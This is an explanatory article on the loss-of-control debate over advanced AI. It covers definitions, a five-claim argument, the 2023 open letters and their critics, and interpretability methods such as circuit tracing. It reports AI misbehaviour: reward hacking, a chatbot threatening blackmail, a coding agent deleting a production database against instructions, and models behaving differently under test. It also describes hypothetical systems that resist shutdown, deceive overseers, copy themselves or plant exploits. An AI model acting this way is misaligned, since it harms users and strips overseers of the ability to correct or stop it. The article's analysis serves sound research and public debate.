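# Could advanced AI outpace its developers' ability to control it? The argument and the objections

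## What is the argument, and what does "control" mean in it?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. Some researchers and company heads believe that the systems now under development could lead to this, arguing that companies are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to understand and direct it. Other researchers consider the prospect implausible. The dispute gained wide public attention through two open letters in 2023. It returned in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, both said that development should go more slowly, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

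The computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines that learn could find strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and do so too fast for the programmers to follow. He gave the example of a war-gaming machine whose rules for winning differ from what the country wants. Such a machine may win on points even if the country is lost as a result.

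### How developers make a model and an agent

The systems in question start as a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are random at first, so the network's output is noise. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the stages that turn this network into a product.

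In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of each text. After each attempt, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Grammar, facts, writing styles and some patterns of reasoning all help with prediction, so the network comes to encode them without developers programming each one in. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

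Post-training makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, then reward preferred behaviour by scoring its answers and shifting its weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Where quality is a matter of judgement, the scores come from people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether the result is right. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues credit this with much of the recent gain on hard problems.

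Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line at any stage. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty instruction and change it. A language model contains no instruction that makes it polite or makes it decline to explain bomb-making. These behaviours come from the combined effect of billions of weights. To change a behaviour, a developer changes the examples or the scores, trains the model again and tests the result, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The score is also only a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

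A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Developers build one by wrapping a model in ordinary software, called "scaffolding", which gives the model a goal, carries out the commands in its output and feeds back the results, repeating until the task is finished. Where a chatbot would list flights, an agent with a browser and a payment card can buy the ticket. Bengio and colleagues say agents' failures are harder to catch in time because an agent may have acted before anyone looks, whereas a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it.

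### Control and alignment

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or stop its behavior when that behavior is unwanted. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its developers intend. A system can be misaligned and still be under control. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot occasionally threatened its users. One message to a philosophy professor read, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned. But it could not carry out the threats, and the company that ran it could retrain or withdraw it.

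Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, state that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. On their account, developers will be able to control a system that robustly pursues their aims, but good enough safeguards might also hold a misaligned system in check. They warn that which safeguards suffice depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would suffice for a very capable one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, argue that a system with the right aims can still malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove every route to losing control. The two positions are compatible only if "robustly" also rules out malfunctions, which stretches the meaning of the word.

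The argument is mainly about developers' control over a model, which can conflict with users' control. A model that faithfully follows its developer's wishes may refuse a user's instructions, so giving the developer more control can leave the user with less.

Full control involves more than obedience. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system does literally what the order says. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order, and under what they call intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on its own estimate of what people would approve, without waiting for an order. Literal obedience is unsafe and occasionally impossible (no system can obey "disobey me"), while complete delegation leaves people no way to steer the system. Practical systems fall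 in the middle of the scale. Giving a system more latitude to interpret an order makes it less likely to do something absurd by following the order literally, but also makes it harder to predict.

### What counts as losing control

The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues uses "loss of control" only for scenarios where nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This wording covers cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 edition's phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether such cases counted.

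The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does. It refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the full clause, which also lists possible sources of the risk, from deception to self-replication. Stix and colleagues give two cases that the Code's definition arguably covers, because the user could not "reliably" direct the system. In one, a model cheats its way to a high test score; in the other, a coding agent wiped an entire production database although its instructions were to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition covers neither, since people regained control without trouble. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader still,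 and would count a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

So two people can easily agree on every fact and still disagree about whether loss of control "has already happened". One AI policy practitioner, in an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), called the concept "poorly defined to date". It helps to have a separate term, "control failure", for smaller events in which a system acts against its developer's limits and people then stop it.

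Stix and colleagues propose three grades, according to severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
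- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. The standard example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. The scenarios they graded came from a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and the others included engineered pandemics and failures of critical infrastructure.

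The grades are more useful for describing events than for measuring them. Stix and colleagues had no independent figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, and their graph cannot distinguish a terrible event that people stop quickly from a milder one that they cannot stop. Even the least costly of the 12 published scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so they all lie well above the deviation line, while the everyday misbehaviour that Stix and colleagues cite lies below it. Much of the dispute is about whether the small events are early forms of the large ones.

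Scenarios also differ in how control is lost. In active loss of control, a system undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people hand over decisions to a system and stop supervising it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they might do this because the system's decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check, because they come to trust those decisions, or because a company that insists on checking may fall behind a rival that does not. Active loss can be deliberate, if someone instructs a system to evade interference, but most of the literature, and most of the argument below, concerns active loss that nobody intended. In these discussions, words such as "resist" and "deceive" describe what a system does and do not imply that it is conscious.

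In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that writers often discuss loss of control at length without first establishing what control is, and so may be trying to solve an undefined problem. They define control as the ability to "set and get goals", which means choosing aims that are plausibly attainable and then reliably achieving them. On this view, control is always relative to somebody and comes in levels. A company may lose control of one product but keep control of its business. People may also lose control without any machine gaining it, as when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI could cause people to lose some control without coming anywhere near superintelligence, an ability far beyond that of people, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

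The complaint is fair for much of the literature, though the 2025 Safety Report does define control in one sentence. More importantly, the new definition changes the question from whether developers can correct a system to whether people can still get what they want. That fits passive loss of control well, since a society could keep every off-switch working and still no longer decide much. The argument about developers concerns the narrower sense of control, which is whether they can see what the system is doing, change it, and stop it.

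### The argument in five claims

People who fear loss of control do not all reason alike, but most versions of the argument contain these steps:

1. Developers do not fully understand their systems and cannot fully predict what they will do.
2. Developers cannot reliably make their systems do what they intend.
3. Greater capability makes both problems worse.
4. Capability is growing faster than the means of control.
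5. So a system may come that nobody can correct.

The first two claims are about the present. They follow from how models are trained, because nobody writes a model's behaviour directly and the scores used in training only approximate what developers want. Neither claim is alarming on its own, as the example of the threatening chatbot shows.

Claim 3 moves the argument from faulty products to something worse. As systems take on harder work, people find it harder to judge whether the work is good, and so to give accurate feedback. A more capable system may find loopholes in its scoring that a weaker one would miss, or behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Some goals, such as staying switched on, are also instrumental, meaning that they are useful for many different ends. A capable system with the wrong aim would therefore have a reason to resist correction, whatever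 that aim was.

Claim 4 compares how quickly models improve with how quickly methods of testing, monitoring and explaining them improve. If the methods kept pace, developers might keep control even if the first three claims were all true. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks agents could carry out on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also reported that testing before release had become less dependable, because models more often distinguished a test from real use.

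Bengio and colleagues also list what a loss of control would require: a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. The five claims cover capability and propensity but hardly cover deployment. Somebody has to give the system an internet connection, permission to run code, and perhaps a role in running a power grid. Proponents usually argue that competition will push somebody to do this. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose version Uuk and colleagues summarise, makes competition an explicit premise. He argues that AI able to disempower humanity is feasible by 2100, and that collective action problems mean somebody will build it. He also argues that some of this AI will be misaligned because alignment is so difficult, and that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because power is useful for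 almost any goal. His conclusion, permanent disempowerment by 2100, is much stronger than claim 5 and needs stronger premises.

The main objections dispute different parts of the argument. Someone can object that existing systems are too limited and still accept claims 1 and 2. The strong form of this objection, that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, denies that the growth in claim 4 will go far enough to produce the system in claim 5. The weak form, that no system has them yet, is consistent with claim 5, which is about a future system, but it bears on how much time remains. Bengio and colleagues held in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities. In July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the two sides disagree about how much that changes.

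Those who trust in gradual deployment, the release of systems in small steps of capability and use, dispute claim 4 and the inference to claim 5. They expect faults to show while still minor, and each repair to improve the means of control. This depends on the faults being visible, and if claim 3 is right that capable systems can behave well in tests and differently afterwards, an unsafe step may look safe.

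Other critics dispute claim 3 directly. The *International AI Safety Report* offers some evidence for their view. Training on human feedback has substantially reduced certain kinds of misbehaviour, such as offensive output. Mistakes in generalising tend to decline as developers supply more examples, and AI systems can already help people check the work of other AI systems. If this pattern holds, more capable systems will be easier to direct, and the argument fails at claim 3.

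One can accept all five claims and still doubt that disaster follows, because claim 5 gives no probability, date or measure of harm. The same report observes that computer viruses have long multiplied in ways that are close to irreversible, yet the internet has not collapsed.

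## What did the 2023 open letters say, and how were they received?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

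### The pause letter

The key sentence describes an "out-of-control race" to build AI systems that no one, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The three verbs match the first two of the argument's five claims. The drafters put the point more strongly than they needed to. A more careful version would have said that no one can fully understand or predict the systems. They gave no source for the sentence and no example of a model that had surprised its makers.

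The letters also used "control" in three senses. They said that the race between companies was out of control, that the systems were beyond reliable control, and that humanity might lose control of its civilization. These are separate claims. For example, companies could be stuck in a race that none dares to leave while each still reliably controls its own systems.

The letter then asks four questions. Should people let machines flood information channels with propaganda? Should they automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilization? Only the last two questions concern loss of control, since a perfectly obedient system could spread propaganda or take people's jobs. Because they are questions, the letter does not have to give a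 probability for either outcome or describe how it would come about. It does assert that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

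The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover every training run above some threshold. Regulators can measure computation, but it is a rough guide to capability because developers also improve models through better methods and data.

Systems that follow the new safety rules would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Prosecutors must meet that standard in a criminal trial, but here developers would have to prove their systems safe, and no one would have to prove them dangerous. In a footnote the drafters claimed "ample legal precedent", citing the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Those principles require only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", which allows for risks worth taking.

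The standard is also hard to reconcile with the key sentence. If nobody can understand or predict these systems, nobody can prove them safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and six months of writing rules would hardly change that. The institute partly conceded the point in its FAQ. It accepted that the governance measures would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would "channel the political will" for them. So six months looks more like an initial political demand than an estimate of how long the research would take.

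The drafters also assumed, without argument, that systems beyond GPT-4 would be harder to control because they would be more powerful (claim 3), and that safety work would not keep pace unless companies slowed down (claim 4). Readers have to find the reasons in twelve books and papers cited in a footnote, some of whose authors objected to the letter within days.

In the FAQ, the institute said it knew of no natural law that would keep AI below human ability, though it added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." It replied to the worry that other countries would use the pause to catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by developing an uncontrollable system. It believed that the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where scientists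 who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA drew up rules for doing them safely. Those scientists worked mostly in universities and were not competing to sell a product, so the precedent is weaker for companies.

Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and economist Daron Acemoglu. The head of Stability AI, which makes image generators, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Some early signatures were false, because the letter leaked before its release and people maliciously added other people's names.

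### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement says in a single 22-word sentence that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

This time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the main AI companies, signed. So did Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and two co-founders of Musk's company xAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google earlier that year to speak freely about the dangers, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not.

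The sentence doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. One signatory might have been thinking of terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus, which requires no loss of control, and another of a system that nobody can switch off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), the Center sorted AI's dangers into eight categories, ranging from AI-designed chemical weapons to synthetic minds that evolve beyond human control. Hinton's remark in that article is about "bad actors" using AI "for bad things". The signatures are therefore good evidence that many well-informed people took extinction seriously in 2023, but much weaker evidence that they feared loss of control in particular.

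The statement also doesn't ask for anything specific, such as a pause, a law or a budget. An executive about to train the next model could hardly have signed the March letter, but could sign this one without changing any plans. The Center wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them, and a short, vague text probably served that aim better than a detailed one. The press release went further. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", though the signatories had not compared the sizes of the two risks. People can reasonably prioritize a smaller risk if hardly anyone is working on it.

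### The fuller case

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, supplied much of the reasoning that the open letters had left out. Its 24 authors included Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several leading Chinese researchers, and *Science* published a later version in 2024.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" began with how fast AI was improving. In 2019 GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems could write software. According to the paper, companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. AI systems can also work faster than people and run as millions of copies.

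Companies were trying to build systems that plan and act on their own. Nobody knew how to align such systems reliably with complex values, so even a careful developer might build one that pursued the wrong goal, and a malicious developer might do so deliberately. To advance that goal, the system could win people's trust, acquire money and influence decision-makers. It could also copy itself across servers like a computer worm, or plant security holes in the code it wrote and exploit them later, and by then it might be too late to intervene.

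Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also described how competition could cause passive loss of control. Companies, governments and armies might each check AI's decisions less, although all of them would prefer to keep checking.

In support of claim 3, they argued that more capable systems are better at getting past oversight, for example by giving false but convincing answers, so some safety problems are unlikely to go away as AI improves. But they qualified nearly every step of their account with "could" or "may". They gave no probability of losing control, and they acknowledged that some of the failures they feared, such as a system pretending to obey, had so far appeared only in theoretical models.

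Their demands also differed from those of the pause letter. They called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to require developers to register models and report incidents, and to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and pause development if worrying capabilities appear. In the meantime, they wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating in advance which safety measures they would take if a model showed a given dangerous ability. A pause triggered by evidence is easier to defend than one that begins on a fixed date. But this approach works only if testers find the ability in time, and the same paper warned that developers discover some abilities well after deployment.

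### What the signatories believed

People can sign a letter without agreeing with all of it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to early signatories of the pause letter to find out which parts they agreed with. Both were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working on a course paper. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then added nearly every early signatory at MIT to raise the response rate. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories, and others answered through online forms.

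Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority also did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter describe, in the words of one anonymous respondent. Struckman and Kupiec published no exact count for either finding. They were more cautious in a shorter article for Communications of the ACM, writing that "many" respondents neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that their main concern was not existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

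The answers varied widely. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this", said Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI. Many respondents worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power in a few companies. They hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act or get the public to pay attention.

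Although many respondents doubted the argument's conclusion, they agreed that companies were rushing out models that experts could not fully understand and therefore could not fully control. The roboticist Alan Winfield called this "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), repeated Wiener's old worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal. Programmers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but Rosman thought that with AI there might be cases where "you only have one shot at getting something right".

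The sample had only 37 people and was far from random. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that it over-represents MIT and people willing to talk to students. It can't be used to estimate what share of the signatories feared loss of control, but it is enough to show that some people signed without expecting a catastrophe.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

One objection came almost at once from researchers whose work the letter cites in a footnote. On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which refers to their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by its informal name. The statement accused the signatories of steering attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread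 of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands.

They also objected to the letter's language. They argued that describing a model as a mind hides the people responsible for it: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' output. They agreed with the letter's request for watermarks and that tech leaders should not decide alone. But they did not want academics to decide either, and asked that people already affected by AI have a say, such as gig workers and those who filter disturbing output for a living.

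Their charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is too strong. Two of its four questions are about propaganda and jobs, and its requests to policymakers include watermarks and liability. In its FAQ the institute reaffirmed its concern about discrimination, misinformation and other present harms, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". But besides disputing the letter's priorities, Gebru and colleagues thought the future risks were hypothetical and the talk of minds a fantasy. If that is right, any attention to those risks is wasted. This part of their objection depends on whether the five claims are true.

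Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom the footnote also cites, had a different complaint because she does take existential risk seriously. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which she co-wrote, argues that existing AI can aggravate other threats to humanity. She mentioned climate change and nuclear war to Reuters and said that "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

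Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone claims their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. This does not fully answer the complaint, because the sentence is about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", a description that Gebru and colleagues reject, and Dori-Hacohen argued that the danger does not depend on AI having such intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cites, stood by the letter.

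A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same objection, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in response why people shouldn't care about both, and about how they are connected. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues similarly argued that present and future risks often have the same causes and remedies.

People can in principle care about both existential risk and immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether they do in practice with three online survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms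 or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing. In the May and June studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

The doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

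One result in the second study did point in the direction the critics predicted. People who read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after statistical adjustment this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study, which had a larger sample, partly to check such findings. It found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

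This is fairly strong evidence that alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a regulator with a fixed number of staff or an editor with one front page has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, concluding that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise.

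For the objection to hold for institutions, a critic would have to establish several things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each alleged effect of the warnings, such as hype or investment, exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it draws attention from current harms. The paper's simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted it, and that the faster development that followed led to the warnings.

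### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics in 2023 also questioned the signatories' motives, though their suspicions differed. Spinellis wrote in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023) that the pause looked like a way to hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Several signatories worked for companies that stood to gain. Musk was an obvious target because his foundation was a major donor to the institute and, soon after the letter came out, news outlets reported that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company".

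Others saw the warnings as advertising for OpenAI. The columnist Brian Merchant argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for someone in Altman's job. When the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times recalled Merchant's remark and reported that another writer, Alex Kantrowitz, suspected the campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say in the rules lawmakers wrote.

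These theories fit the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Altman did not sign the pause letter, and a pause would have stopped OpenAI's most important work, so the letter is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI. The extinction statement required nothing of the companies, but a marketing motive does not explain why academics signed it or why Hinton left Google to give such warnings.

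People with a stake in a claim can still be right. If they give reasons, as the October 2023 paper does, readers can check the reasons and ignore the motive. The extinction statement gives no reasons, so its persuasiveness depends on how much readers trust the people who signed it. Doubts about motive therefore weaken it more than they weaken the other letter.

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the improvement of AI so that risk prevention could keep up. He noted that people had accused his company, Anthropic, of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted regulation it could bend to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more careful version of the objection that month. He granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that it "takes a back seat" to commerce, since Amodei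 was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic".

Karpf's best example is the proposal to place outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, with the same kind of access as employees. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks have supervisors because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expected the evaluators either to apply for jobs at the company or to be outmatched by its staff. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

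None of this counts against the five claims. A reader can agree with Karpf about evaluators and still think that AI is outpacing its developers' ability to control it. If companies that sincerely fear the technology still put their commercial plans first, their behavior supports the argument's premise about competition.

### What followed

No pause took place. The Decoder, an AI news site, judged in October 2025 that the letter had made headlines but had not affected the industry's pace. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist and signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, believed in spring 2023 that companies were moving more slowly than they otherwise would have, but he added that it was impossible to know.

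In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence. More than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

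The 2025 ban was a larger demand than the 2023 pause. The pause letter called for a halt of at least six months, whereas the ban had no end date and would be lifted only when two conditions were met. A majority of the public could keep it in place even if scientists were satisfied. But the ban was less restrictive in another way, because it applied only to systems that outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. A company could keep training models more powerful than GPT-4 and its successors as long as they stayed below that level. Someone would therefore have to predict which training run would cross it, and if developers cannot predict what their next system will be able to do, the ban may take effect too late.

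In 2026 staff at the leading laboratories published an open letter calling for the means to slow AI development deliberately, and some of the people running the companies supported it. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that Amodei had signed it and Anthropic had endorsed it. That autumn a group of online video creators started a public petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2026), which begins, "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it." It calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

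## Do developers understand their systems, and can they predict what the next one will do?

Claim 1 of the argument is about both understanding and prediction, and either part can be true without the other. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses without a theory of gravity, and geologists know what causes earthquakes but cannot predict when the next one will happen.

### Why a model's weights do not read as reasons

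A developer can inspect every weight in its model and record every intermediate value the model computes, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. If a neural network is used to refuse someone a loan, the refusal results from a vast number of multiplications and additions, and usually no single weight represents the applicant's income. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attributes this difficulty to training, in which people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

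Researchers first tried to understand networks one unit at a time, by finding which inputs make each unit respond. This sometimes works. Barez and colleagues describe a 2014 study of an image-recognition network whose early layers responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Other researchers found units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

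But many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has more concepts to represent than units, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm to the model's performance, since any one passage of text involves only a few of the concepts, but it means that a list of what each unit responds to explains very little.

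### What interpretability researchers do

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. One prominent method is circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. It separates the overlapping patterns and then follows how they influence one another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3, a small Google model, in roughly these steps:

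1. Researchers run many inputs through the model and record what goes into and comes out of certain layers.
2. They train a simpler network, called a transcoder, to imitate each of these layers. It has a large stock of components, called features, but may use only a few at a time. This restriction tends to make each feature respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.
3. They put the transcoders in place of the layers. The result is a "replacement model", which people can read more easily than the original.
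4. They choose one prompt and freeze the nonlinear parts of the calculation at the values they took on that prompt. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product, *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the first feature is and *w* is the strength of the connection between them.
5. They draw these influences as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. Human experts then work out what the graph means.

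According to *WASD* (2026), the method is attractive because researchers need to examine only a small fraction of the units to analyse the model's behaviour. They can also check the graph by interfering with the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the graph showed a real intermediate step, because a merely plausible explanation would not have shown them what to change.

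### How much an explanation covers

Researchers have come close to fully explaining how very small networks work. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer network they had trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after 112. They found that the network had learned to turn each number into a rotation around a circle and add the rotations.

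Explanations of large models have gaps. A transcoder never imitates its layer exactly, so researchers add "error nodes" to the graph to represent what it misses. Two scores measure how much of the influence in the graph avoids these nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to answer that passes only through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the influence arriving at each point in the graph comes from a source other than an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, and the best reached 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. So about 38% of the influence passed through at least one error node. The replacement score is lower because small losses at each step compound along a path.

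Neither number measures how much a person understands, because a feature can be influential even if no one knows what it represents. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The graphs also cannot show why the model drew on particular parts of the text, because in step 4 researchers deliberately freeze the attention patterns that determine which parts it draws on.

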